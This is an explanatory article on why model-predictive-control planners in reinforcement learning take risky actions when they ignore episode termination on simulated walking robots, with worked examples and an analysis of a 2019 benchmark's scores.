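# Planners that ignore episode termination in model-based reinforcement learning: why they take risks and which fixes have been tried

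## What are early termination and planning with a model?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Some agents also have a model, which simulates their surroundings. Planning with a model means trying out possible futures in it before each move. Researchers test such agents on simulated robot tasks, many of which end as soon as the robot falls over. This rule is called early termination. If the futures tried out in the model continue past the fall, the planner counts reward that the agent can never collect.

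The vocabulary is small. At each step the agent observes a state (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), chooses an action (the torques at its motors) and receives a number, the reward. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state. The rule that produces the new state from the old state and the action is the environment's dynamics. A run of steps from a starting state to a stop is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

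G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A model-free agent learns how to act directly from experience, without representing the dynamics. A model-based agent is either given the dynamics or learns an approximation of them from experience, usually in the hope of needing far less experience.

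### Two ways for an episode to stop

Much of this research runs on Gymnasium, an open-source library that continues the older OpenAI Gym and gives agents a standard interface to environments. An agent calls "reset" to begin an episode and "step" to carry out one action. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, separate two signals that "step" can return. Termination means the agent has reached a state that ends the task, whether by success, failure or some other condition, while truncation means the episode used up its allotted steps when it could have continued.

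The difference matters when an agent estimates future reward, because it should count none after termination but should still count what it would have gone on to collect after truncation. Suppose the last step gives a reward of 1, the agent values the state it has just reached at 100, and γ is 0.99. The estimated return from that step is 1 if the episode terminated there and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it was truncated. Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect on behaviour with a car race. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, the agent may cross the line in a way that would wreck the car a moment later, because the crash would not reduce its reward. If finishing truncates the episode, the agent has reason to drive as though the race went on.

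Programmers confused termination and truncation for years. Before version 0.26, Gym returned a single flag, "done", for both, and recorded which had occurred in a side channel that many people overlooked. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, reports in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the distinction correctly. DQN is a well-known model-free algorithm. The library now returns "terminated" and "truncated" separately. The foundation counts a deadline that is part of the task itself as termination, in which case the agent needs to observe the time remaining. The newer robot-training library mjlab makes the same distinction, treating a fall as a termination and a time-out as a truncation.

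### The walking tasks

Most of the evidence on planners and termination comes from a handful of simulated bodies that earn reward for moving forward. They run in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The documentation pages for version 5 of the tasks, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Half Cheetah*, give these default rules:

| Task | Body | The episode terminates when | 1,000 steps last |
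|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, 3 motors, moves in a vertical plane | torso height is 0.7 m or less, torso tilt reaches 0.2 rad (about 11°) either way, or another state reading leaves ±100 | 8 s |
| Walker2d | two legs, 6 motors, moves in a vertical plane | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, torso tilt exceeds 1 rad (about 57°), or a state value stops being finite | 8 s |
| Ant | four legs, 8 motors, three dimensions | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m, or a state value stops being finite | 50 s |
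| Humanoid | two legs and two arms, 17 motors, three dimensions | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 15 s |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, 6 motors, moves in a vertical plane | never | 50 s |

All five truncate at 1,000 steps. The four that can terminate also give a constant reward, called an alive bonus, for each step the body is within bounds.

These rules detect falls only roughly. A lean of 12 degrees ends a Hopper episode even if the leg could have recovered. Ant's rule doesn't check tilt, so an overturned Ant carries on if its torso stays above 0.2 m. Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also have an upper height limit, so a high enough leap ends the episode. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the simulated bodies to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots, though it notes that they have become standard tests.

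HalfCheetah is an important exception because it has no early termination. The robot can land on its back and slide along for the rest of the episode, and the only consequence is any speed it loses. Ignoring termination therefore causes no planning error there.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) also presents tasks that have no time limit in principle and, with one exception, no terminal states. It cuts episodes at 1,000 steps only to measure performance. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a perfect score is 1,000. The suite marks a true terminal state by returning a discount of 0, which happens only in a linear control task with no falling body. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same software, keeps this design. The suite has its own Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, which are easily confused with the rival tasks of the same names. A Control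 Suite walker that falls loses reward while it is on the ground, but the episode continues and it may get up again.

Planning researchers rely heavily on these tasks. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on MPC (the planning method described below), takes 39 of its 103 test tasks from the Control Suite. A high score on those 39 tasks doesn't indicate whether a planner handles termination well.

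### Why designers end episodes early

Early termination ends an episode when the agent reaches a bad state, such as a fall, from which a walking robot would learn little about walking. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) describes it as standard practice in model-free learning, where it keeps the agent out of unpromising states and, on real hardware, out of damaging ones. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds that it shortens episodes and reduces the set of behaviours to search. The agent also doesn't need to learn what to do after violating a constraint, because an ideal agent never violates one.

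Sun and colleagues make the argument precise. They replace a task that has forbidden states with one in which any violation sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it cannot leave, with a final reward rₑ. If rₑ is low enough, the best behaviour in the new task is also the best permitted behaviour in the old one. They then compare the most reward a learner can lose in each task while learning that behaviour. For a task with S states, of which F are forbidden and inescapable, this worst-case loss is at least S / (S − F + 1) times as large without termination as with it. With 1,000 states and 400 forbidden ones, that minimum ratio is 1,000 / 601, or about 1.7. The proof assumes a finite number of states and no randomness, so for a walking robot it explains why termination reduces the loss, but not by how much.

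Sun and colleagues' locomotion experiment gives a better idea of how much early termination helps. They trained TD3, a model-free algorithm, and a variant with a memory of recent steps on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid tasks, with and without early termination. Both learned to move when falls ended the episode, but neither succeeded on any of the three tasks when episodes continued after a fall. The alive bonus could have distorted this comparison, because without termination an agent on Hopper would collect the full 1,000 points of bonus whatever it did. They therefore removed the bonus during training, so it did not contribute to the successful runs.

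Agents may be able to learn to walk without termination. Wang and colleagues ran TD3 on a version of Hopper that never terminates and whose reward includes a penalty for departing from standing height. TD3 reached a return of 2,245, more than twice the return for standing still. A reward that encourages good posture can apparently substitute in part for termination.

Early termination also has a drawback, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. An agent that has to stop at the boundary gathers no experience from beyond it and less from nearby. This slows learning for a model-free agent, and if the agent must fit a model of the dynamics, it also leaves a region where the model has no data.

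In 2019, Wang and colleagues wrote that model-based work had not yet used early termination. They built several of their tasks in two versions, a plain one and one with the suffix "ET" that ends the episode when the body leaves its permitted range. They found that several kinds of model-based methods struggled with the ET versions.

### Planning one step at a time

The planners in question use model predictive control, or MPC. At every step of the real episode the agent goes through the same routine:

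1. It takes the current state as the starting point.
2. It proposes many candidate sequences of H actions each, where H is the planning horizon.
3. It runs the model forward along each sequence and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. It settles on one sequence and carries out only the first action.
5. It observes the state that actually results, and plans again from there.

In symbols, the score of a candidate is

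J(a₀, …, a_{H−1}) = r(ŝ₀, a₀) + r(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + r(ŝ_{H−1}, a_{H−1}),

where ŝ₀ is the current state and the model f supplies each later one, ŝ_{h+1} = f(ŝ_h, a_h). Replanning at every step limits the damage from a poor prediction, since the agent never commits to more than one action.

The horizon H is much shorter than the episode. Wang and colleagues tried values between 10 and 100. On Hopper, where a step lasts 0.008 seconds, a horizon of 30 covers about a quarter of a second. At step H the planner stops adding up rewards but nothing happens in the environment, so the end of the plan is different from both termination and truncation.

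Finding a good action sequence is hard because a 30-step plan consists of 90 numbers for Hopper and 510 for Humanoid. Three search methods are common.

Random shooting is the simplest method. The planner draws every candidate at random from the range of allowed actions, scores them all and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues used between 500 and 2,000 candidates per step.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for a plan in rounds. In each round, it samples candidate action sequences from a bell curve, keeps a small elite with the highest scores, and moves and narrows the curve to match that elite. After a few rounds, the candidates cluster around a good plan. A typical setting in the 2019 benchmark was 500 candidates with an elite of 50.

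Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the candidates, giving candidate k a weight proportional to exp(J_k / λ), where J_k is its score. The temperature λ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, ranging from nearly all the weight on the best candidate when λ is very small to nearly equal weights when λ is very large.

To see how the methods differ, suppose three candidates score 10, 9 and 5, and their first actions are torques of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.8. Random shooting applies 0.4. CEM with an elite of two recentres its curve on 0.3 and samples again. MPPI with λ = 1 gives the three candidates weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and applies 0.34. All three methods rely entirely on the scores, so if a sequence's score is too high, a better search will only find that sequence more reliably.

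### Where the model comes from

Sometimes the planner can use the real simulator as its model, so its predictions contain no error. Researchers call this planning with ground-truth dynamics. It helps them diagnose failures, because any that remain must come from the search, the horizon or the score. More often, the agent has to learn its model from experience.

The best-known planner of the second kind is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Kurtland Chua and three co-authors published in 2018. PETS trains several neural networks on the same experience. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state, which captures randomness in the environment. Disagreement among the networks captures the agent's uncertainty where data are scarce. The planner simulates each candidate action sequence through the ensemble and scores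 it by its average predicted reward. Wang and colleagues tested PETS with random shooting and with CEM, and neither version chose actions fast enough to control their robot in real time.

Computing the score J requires only a model of the dynamics and a reward function, so it does not account for the end of an episode. The 2019 benchmark gave its model-based agents the reward function directly, but the termination rule is separate. Gymnasium, for example, has an alternative interface that splits an environment into its mathematical parts, with separate functions for transitions, rewards and the test for a terminal state. Towers and colleagues point out that this test matches no element of the classical formalism, in which theorists usually represent termination as an absorbing state with zero reward. A physics engine has no such state. It computes the motion of a fallen Hopper just as it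 does that of an upright one, and the planner will keep counting reward for forward speed after the fall unless the programmer specifies when to stop.

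## Why does a planner that ignores termination choose risky actions?

A planner that ignores termination credits a plan with reward for steps that the real episode would never reach. On tasks that reward forward speed, much of this extra credit goes to plans that end in a fall, because throwing the body forward is a quick way to gain speed. Counting reward only up to termination removes the extra credit, but it doesn't always change which plan scores highest.

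### Two ways to score a plan

Write r_h for the predicted reward at simulated step h. The unaware score is the usual MPC score, a plain sum over the planning horizon:

J_unaware = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}

The aware score multiplies each reward by an indicator m_h, which is 1 as long as none of the simulated states ŝ₀, …, ŝ_h has met the termination condition, and 0 from then on:

J_aware = m₀r₀ + m₁r₁ + … + m_{H−1}r_{H−1}

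The reward for the step that leads into the fall still counts, because the robot was within bounds when it took that step. All later rewards are set to zero, even if the simulated robot gets up again. This zero padding has the same effect as the zero-reward absorbing state that theorists use to represent termination.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, write the general objective of MPC in the unaware form, apart from a discount factor. (TD-MPC2 is an agent that plans with MPPI in a learned model.)

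The two scores differ by the reward the model predicts after termination, which one might call phantom reward. If no candidate plan terminates within H steps, there is no phantom reward and the two planners choose the same actions. If some do, the planner that ignores termination can rank a plan that leads to a fall above a better one if the phantom reward exceeds the difference in their true scores.

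Phantom reward can also be negative. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Hopper's reward includes a penalty of 3(z − 1.3)², where z is the height of the torso in metres, so a torso one metre too low loses 3 points per step. Random actions on the version that never terminates scored about −2,573 over 1,000 steps. With a reward like this, even a planner that ignores termination has a reason to stay off the ground, and zero padding removes that reason by replacing the negative rewards with 0. Ignoring termination encourages falls only when the reward function gives a fallen or falling body more reward than careful walking would earn.

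### A safe gait and a fast one

Suppose a robot has only two plans. A safe gait earns 1 per step and never falls. A fast gait earns 3 per step and falls after 20 steps, but the model carries on past the fall and keeps predicting 3 per step. The scores depend on the horizon:

| Horizon H | Safe gait, either score | Fast gait, unaware score | Fast gait, aware score | Aware planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
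| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | fast |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | fast |
| 60 | 60 | 180 | 60 | either |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 60 | safe |

The unaware planner picks the fast gait at every horizon H, because it predicts a return of 3H for the fast gait and only H for the safe one. Over a real episode of 1,000 steps, the safe gait earns 1,000 and the fast gait earns 60.

The most important row is H = 30, where zero padding removes all 30 points of phantom reward but the fast gait still outscores the safe one by 60 to 30. The planner chooses to fall even though it has the exact termination rule and forecasts the fall perfectly. Falling loses the 970 steps of safe walking that would have come after the plan, but neither score includes those steps.

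More generally, if the safe gait earns s per step and the fast gait earns f per step for k steps, a planner that accounts for termination chooses the safe gait only when H is greater than fk/s. In this example, the threshold is 3 × 20 / 1 = 60 steps. If the fast gait earned 5 per step, the threshold would be 100 steps.

A planner can also make up for a short horizon by adding an end-of-plan value V, a learned estimate of the return still to come. With H = 30, the safe gait then scores 30 + V, while the fast gait still scores 60 because no reward follows termination. The planner therefore switches to the safe gait if V is above 30. The correct value of V is 970, so the estimate could be thirty times too low and the planner would still choose the safe gait.

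Adding a value estimate V to each plan's score discourages falling only if the planner withholds V from plans that have terminated. Suppose the planner ignores termination, and its value function, having no data on fallen robots, gives them the same value as upright ones. The scores become 30 + V and 90 + V, so the plan in which the robot falls wins whatever V is. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), which extends TD-MPC2 to tasks that end when the robot falls, says that a planner has to cut off both the simulated rewards and the value estimates at termination.

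An experiment on TD-MPC2 gives some idea of how much a short-horizon planner depends on the value it adds at the end of each plan. The complete agent plans 3 steps ahead and adds this value because, as Hansen and colleagues note, maximising reward over H steps alone gives behaviour that is only locally optimal and unlikely to solve the full task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) kept the agent's learned dynamics, dropped its reward and value predictions, and scored plans by how close they brought a pendulum or a pole on a cart to balancing upright. With horizons of up to 10 steps, the planner did about as well as random actions. It needed between 20 and 50 steps to swing the pole up, and at those horizons the version that observes the physical state scored around 900, about the same as the complete agent. No fall ends the episode in these tasks, so a short horizon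 can ruin a plan even without a mistake about termination.

The better choice also depends on the discount factor. Walking safely forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), and the fast gait has a return of 3(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 these are 100 and about 55. At γ = 0.95 they are 20 and about 38, so the fast gait has the higher return even though it ends in a fall. Below γ ≈ 0.98, a planner with a perfect value function would therefore still choose the fast gait.

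### The point of no return

In the example so far, the robot can change gait at any time. But real bodies have momentum, so termination can become unavoidable well before the robot meets the condition for it.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it isn't itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. In their example, a car hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to avoid it, even if the driver brakes at once. They assume that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, H*, after the agent enters any irrecoverable state. If the planner's horizon is longer than H*, every plan whose first action enters such a state also contains the violation, so a planner with an accurate model can avoid entering it. For the car, the planner needs to look no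 further ahead than the time it takes to brake to a halt.

If a planner has H = 30 and a robot's current course ends in a fall 40 steps ahead, the fall first appears in the simulated states at step 10, when it is 30 steps away. If the robot has to start recovering at least 35 steps before the fall, its last chance is at step 5, before the fall appears in any plan. If 25 steps are enough, the robot can start recovering as late as step 15, which gives the planner about five steps to react.

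A planner may still respond too late even when its plan includes the fall, because under zero padding a fall near the end of the plan removes only the last few rewards. In the two-gait example, when the fast gait is 29 steps from a fall, it scores 87 and the safe gait scores 30, so the aware planner keeps running. It is still running with 20 steps left (60 against 30) and with 11 left (33 against 30). The safe gait scores higher only with 9 steps left, by 30 to 27. If the robot can still recover at that point, the planner has done well, because it collected the high reward and avoided the fall. If recovery takes 15 steps, the planner responded too late, even though the fall had been in its plan for about 20 steps. A rule that rejects any plan containing a fall would have made the planner switch gaits as soon as the fall appeared. Thomas and colleagues get a similar effect by giving a large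 penalty in unsafe states instead of zero reward.

A standing robot can be roughly modelled as a weight balanced on a one-metre stick. If nothing corrects it, a 2° lean grows to about 2.6° in 0.24 seconds, the length of a 30-step plan on Hopper. It takes about 0.8 seconds, or nearly 100 Hopper steps, to reach the 11° at which the episode ends. These figures are only indicative, because a real Hopper pushes off and leaves the ground, but they fit the horizons that Wang and colleagues chose for PETS. The researchers recommend a horizon of 30 for simpler tasks but found 100 best for Hopper and Walker2d, and they warn that a short horizon can cause a catastrophic drop in performance when episodes end early.

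The obvious response is to plan further ahead, but this has costs. Nobody gives the planner H*, and working it out would require the very dynamics that the agent is trying to learn. Thomas and colleagues point out that a longer simulation also gives prediction errors more opportunity to compound, since each imperfect prediction becomes the input to the next one. They settled on 10 steps after finding it slightly better than 5. (Their agent uses the simulated steps to train a policy, and does not search for a plan at every move.)

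*HaM-World* (2026) measured the trade-off by varying only the horizon of a CEM planner on four tasks, with the same learned model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, three tasks scored 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's normal setting of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. In the TD-MPC2 experiment, the version that works from camera images similarly levelled off at about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart, well short of 900, as errors built up over the longer simulations.

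### Replanning does not guarantee a way out

MPC replans at every step, so it can correct a bad plan before any harm is done, but only while a safe action remains.

Control engineers usually handle forbidden states with a constraint that no plan may include them. A planner that satisfies this constraint can still reach a state from which every plan violates it. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) describes a case in which the planner finds a permitted plan at two consecutive steps, but at the third every action breaks the constraint. The paper attributes this to the planning horizon, because planners with shorter horizons behave more aggressively. The analysis uses an exact model, so better predictions would not have prevented the failure.

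Engineers call the missing guarantee recursive feasibility. It means that if a permitted plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that replanning does not provide it automatically. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, explains the standard way to obtain it, which is to require every plan to end inside a terminal set. From any state in this set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. The argument goes as follows:

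1. The planner finds a permitted plan of H actions that ends in the terminal set.
2. The robot carries out the first action, which leaves H − 1 actions that are still valid.
3. The state at the end of those actions is in the terminal set, so the planner can add one more action that stays there.
4. The result is a new permitted plan of H actions. The planner may find a better one, but it always has this one to fall back on.

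For a walking robot, a simple terminal set would be standing still in balance. Every plan would then have to bring the robot to a stop by its end, which would rule out the fast gait whenever stopping took longer than the plan allowed. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that requiring a standstill may drastically reduce the set of states from which the controller can operate. Larger terminal sets are extremely hard to compute for systems with nonlinear dynamics, such as legged robots. A long enough horizon would also work, but there is generally no way to tell how long it must be.

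The ideal terminal set contains every state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. It excludes exactly what Thomas and colleagues call violations and irrecoverable states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies the terminal set as the part of MPC responsible for safety beyond the horizon. In reinforcement learning, an end-of-plan value serves much the same purpose but is weaker, because it penalizes a plan that ends badly without forbidding it. A large enough reward along the way can still outweigh the penalty. Neither method is safe if the model is wrong, since the argument above assumes that the first action leads to the predicted state.

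### A humanoid that lost its balance

A planner's risky choices can also go unnoticed if the test ends before their consequences appear. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a model-free agent on Hopper with a time limit and included the remaining time in its observations. The agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". The dive gained distance, and the agent would have fallen only after the episode ended.

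*MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (Meser, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem with MPC on a simulated humanoid robot. The planner looked 0.35 seconds ahead and used the benchmark's own reward for the Walk task in HumanoidBench, a set of 27 simulated tasks. Its total reward was fairly high when the episode stopped at two seconds, but the robot was not keeping its balance at the end. When the episode continued past two seconds, the median reward per step fell almost to zero.

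The two-second figure is theirs. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ends the Walk task after 1,000 steps or when the pelvis drops below a height of 0.2. Its robot acts 50 times a second, so 1,000 actions would take 20 seconds. Its physics engine advances 0.002 seconds at a time, so 1,000 physics steps take two seconds, and the two groups were probably counting different steps.

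Meser and colleagues attribute the loss of balance to the short episodes, in which the robot has no further task to prepare for. This is only partly convincing for Walk, because the planner optimised 0.35 seconds at a time and the costs they describe don't depend on when the episode ends. It would presumably have taken the same actions in a longer episode, so the two-second limit seems to have hidden the failure rather than caused it.

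The short planning horizon is a more likely cause. In 0.35 seconds, the one-metre stick from the earlier estimate goes from a lean of 2° to about 3.3°, still far from a fall. Other explanations are weaker here. Prediction error is unlikely to be the cause, because the planner used the MuJoCo simulator as its model. Phantom reward must also have been small, because HumanoidBench multiplies the reward for speed by terms for head height and upright posture, so a robot on the ground earns almost nothing. The search may have contributed, since the planner had only 10 rounds to improve each plan.

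Changing the reward fixed the problem. Meser and colleagues added penalties for, among other things, a low head, a centre of mass that isn't over the feet, and departures from a normal posture. In a comparison of six runs, the robot with these penalties kept receiving the maximum reward of 1 per step well past the two-second mark. The new terms penalize an unbalanced posture immediately, so the planner can respond to a developing fall before the fall itself is close enough to appear in a plan.

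### Three causes to keep apart

A planner can therefore choose a fall for three different reasons, and the two gaits can illustrate each of them.

The planner counts reward after the episode would have ended. With a planning horizon of H = 100, it scores the fast gait at 300 and the safe one at 100, so it chooses the fast gait. The remedy is to stop counting reward once the episode would have ended.

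**A short look-ahead** can make a planner choose risky actions even when it accounts for termination correctly. The reward lost to a fall may lie beyond the planning horizon, or the planner may foresee the fall only when it is too late to avoid it. With a horizon of H = 30, a termination-aware planner scores the fast gait at 60 and the safe one at 30, so it chooses the fast gait. A longer horizon or a value estimate at the end of the plan can help.

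A planner that counts reward correctly and looks far enough ahead can still choose the risky gait if its learned model is wrong about when the robot falls. Suppose H = 100 and the model predicts that the fast gait falls at step 40, when it really falls at step 20. The fast gait then scores 120 and beats the safe gait's 100, although it will really earn 60. Any predicted fall at step 34 or later leads to the same choice. The planner also chooses the fast gait if the model predicts that gait's fall correctly but wrongly predicts that the safe gait falls after 50 steps, because the safe gait then scores 50 against the fast gait's 60. Fixing these errors requires a better model, and in particular better data from states where the robot is close to falling.

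Experiments can separate these causes to some extent. Planning with ground-truth dynamics rules out a misplaced boundary. Under those dynamics, comparing unaware and aware planners at the same horizon shows the effect of missing termination, and lengthening the aware planner's horizon shows the effect of short look-ahead. The last comparison is the hardest to interpret because a longer horizon also makes the search harder. A Hopper plan grows from 90 numbers to 300 when H goes from 30 to 100, so a disappointing result at the longer horizon may only mean that the search failed to find a good plan. With a learned model, a longer horizon also adds prediction error.

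The causes can also mask one another. Making the planner aware of termination at H = 30 leaves it on the fast gait, as does extending the unaware planner's horizon to 100. Only the two changes together produce the safe gait. Someone who tested just one of them would see no benefit and might wrongly conclude that the change was useless.

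## What happens when the planner has a perfect model?

Wang and colleagues' 2019 benchmark tested planners with ground-truth dynamics on Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, so the results can't be explained by a model misplacing the termination boundary. Planners that ignored termination scored very badly on all three robots. Applying the termination rule during planning restored much of the score on Ant. Walker2D also needed a longer planning horizon, and scores on Hopper were poor either way.

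### The benchmark

The test is in the appendix of a much larger comparison by Wang and colleagues. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning had often designed their own test environments, and some had not released their code, so it was unclear how the algorithms compared. Wang and colleagues ran 11 model-based algorithms and four model-free ones on 18 environments based on OpenAI Gym, with tasks from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body. Each algorithm had 200,000 steps of experience per environment and was run with four random seeds.

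Three of the model-based algorithms train a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) on data simulated in a learned model. Four use the model's derivatives to improve the agent's behaviour. The remaining four search for action sequences by random shooting or the cross-entropy method (CEM), and one of these then switches to a model-free learner. No algorithm performed best across the benchmark.

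Wang and colleagues also named three obstacles for future work, including the "early-termination dilemma". A model-based agent can end its simulated episodes early to match the real ones, but the team found this hard to build into the existing algorithms.

### Scores with and without the termination rule

These are the mean returns for CEM with ground-truth dynamics:

| Robot | Episodes never terminate | Unaware planner | Aware planner | Aware planner, H = 100 |
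|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12,115 | 226 | 8,074 | 4,340 |
| Hopper | 3,232 | 257 | 261 | 818 |
| Walker2D | 7,720 | 255 | 105 | 6,310 |

In the first column of scores, the episode runs to its full length whatever the robot does. In the other three, the real episode ends when the robot leaves its permitted range. The planning horizon is 30 steps except in the last column.

On Ant, the unaware planner earned less than 2% of the score it could reach without termination. The aware planner earned two-thirds of that score, but lost almost half of the gain when the horizon grew to 100 steps. On Walker2D, awareness did not help at 30 steps, but at 100 steps the aware planner reached 82% of the score without termination. On Hopper, the planner's score roughly tripled at 100 steps but was still below the 1,000 or so points it would have received for standing still.

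Each condition had only four runs, so small differences in this table mean little. Hopper's scores of 257 and 261 are effectively the same. Walker2D's drop from 255 to 105 may also be due to chance, and both scores are very poor.

On Ant, random shooting with the termination rule scored 2,084, about a quarter of what CEM scored with the same rule and the same perfect model. Wang and colleagues list the same mean (2,083.8) and spread (537.2) for random shooting at a horizon of 100. Separate sets of runs would hardly ever agree to the decimal place, so one entry is probably a copy of the other. The match is therefore not evidence that random shooting performs equally well at both horizons.

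### One controller, stopped early

The first two columns of scores should come from the same controller, because an unaware planner scores its plans the same way whether or not real episodes can terminate. If the model, reward and search settings are also the same, it will behave the same way in both versions of the task until an episode terminates, apart from randomness in the search. In that case, the unaware Ant collected its 226 points before leaving its permitted range, early in the kind of run that earns about 12,000 points without termination.

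The scores also give a rough idea of how soon this happened. Each step earns an alive bonus of 1, so a robot with a return of 226 lasted at most 226 steps if it averaged at least 1 point per step. If it earned 12.1 points per step from the start, its average without termination, it lasted only 19 steps. The same arithmetic gives 80 to 257 steps for Hopper and 33 to 255 for Walker2D. The true figures are probably in between, because a robot that starts at rest needs time to build up speed. The upper limits aren't strict, since the reward also includes penalties. For example, a Hopper crouching at a height of 0.7 m would lose 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 points per step, which cancels the bonus. Still, a robot would have to behave very strangely to last 1,000 steps with a return this low.

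In Gym, the reward for moving forward is the robot's speed in metres per second. If the benchmark uses the same units, Ant's 12.1 points per step, minus the bonus of 1, imply an average speed of at least 11.1 m/s when episodes never terminate. That is faster than the average speed of a 100-metre world record, and the Farama Foundation describes the robot as only 75 cm tall. The minimum is 6.7 m/s for Walker2D and 2.2 m/s for Hopper. The real speeds must have been somewhat higher, because the penalties reduce the reward.

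At these speeds, the robots are unlikely to have simply fallen over and stayed down. A Walker2D that averages 6.7 m/s covers about 54 metres in an eight-second episode, and it leaves its permitted range within about two seconds. It must have kept moving quickly afterwards, whether by recovering its balance or by tumbling.

Ant can leave the range without falling. Its torso starts at 0.75 m and the upper limit is 1 m, so an upward speed of about 2.2 m/s would carry it over the limit. That is a fifth of the forward speed estimated above, and an ordinary bound at a gallop might be enough.

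The perfect model therefore correctly predicted that more reward was available beyond the boundary, but the planner was solving a version of the task without termination. Readers can only infer how much of the resulting motion was dangerous, because Wang and colleagues don't report speeds or numbers of falls, and their project page doesn't describe any gaits.

This also limits what we can conclude from comparing returns across the two versions. The 12,115 points on Ant include motion that would end an episode under the termination rule. The best gait the rule permits may earn far less, so 8,074 could be close to the best possible score. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the aware planner lost a third of its ability.

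A return also depends on both speed and survival time. The aware planner could earn 8,074 points on Ant by averaging about 7 m/s for the full 50 seconds, or by averaging 11 m/s and leaving the allowed range after 33 seconds. The possibilities are narrower for Walker2D. If the aware planner with 100 steps earned no more per step than the planner without termination, its episodes lasted at least 817 of a possible 1,000 steps on average, so the search had clearly found plans that stayed in bounds most of the time.

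### The scores in the main table

Wang and colleagues' main results table lists the ground-truth planners next to the algorithms that learn a model. For the tasks with early termination, its scores for both CEM and random shooting are the unaware scores from the appendix. CEM with perfect dynamics earns 226 on Ant and 255 on Walker2D in that table, so someone who reads only the table would naturally conclude that planning fails on these tasks even with a perfect model.

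That conclusion is wrong for two of the three robots. The best scores for termination-aware planners in the appendix are 36 times as high as those in the main table on Ant and 25 times as high on Walker2D. The main table measures what a planner loses by ignoring termination, so its scores can't serve as an upper limit for planning with a learned model. If an algorithm learned its own model and scored 1,000 on the terminating Ant, it would seem to have outperformed planning with a perfect model, when it had only outperformed a planner with the wrong objective.

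The benchmark's software has a setting that makes the planner check whether an episode has terminated, and its instructions call for using it on the terminating versions of Ant and Hopper. Anyone who follows them may get scores closer to those in the aware columns than to those in the published main table.

### Why did Ant need only the termination rule?

The most likely reason is that 30 steps cover much more time on Ant. This is an inference from the simulators' settings, and the benchmark did not test it.

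According to the Farama Foundation, Ant holds each action for five physics steps of 0.01 seconds, or 0.05 seconds. Walker2d and Hopper hold each action for four physics steps of 0.002 seconds, or 0.008 seconds. The version histories list no change to these defaults, so the 2019 environments probably used the same ones.

| Robot | 30 steps | 100 steps | Time for the torso to drop to its lower limit |
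|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.5 s | 5 s | 0.33 s (7 steps) |
| Hopper | 0.24 s | 0.8 s | 0.33 s (42 steps) |
| Walker2D | 0.24 s | 0.8 s | 0.30 s (38 steps) |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the legs suddenly stop supporting the robot and the torso falls freely from its starting height (0.75 m for Ant, 1.25 m for the others) to the height at which the episode ends. Even in this extreme case, Walker2D takes 38 steps to fall that far, so the episode would end after a 30-step plan is over. Ant takes 7 steps, which leaves 23 steps of its plan with no reward.

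A robot can also leave its range by tipping over. Walker2D would have to rotate at an average of about 240° per second to reach its tilt limit within 30 steps of standing upright. At H = 30, the aware and unaware planners would therefore give exactly the same scores to most Walker2D plans that begin in a safe posture. Their scores would differ only once the robot was already falling, with less than a quarter of a second left to respond. A horizon of 100 steps covers 0.8 seconds, which gives the planner some chance to respond. Ant's 30-step horizon covered almost twice as much time.

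Hopper fits this explanation less well. At H = 100 the planner looks 0.8 seconds ahead, as it does for Walker2D, yet Hopper scored only 818. Its tilt limit is a fifth of Walker2D's, and it has no second foot to put down when it starts to tip. Perhaps the planner needs to look even further ahead, or perhaps the search can't find the few plans that keep Hopper within 11° of upright; the scores don't show which.

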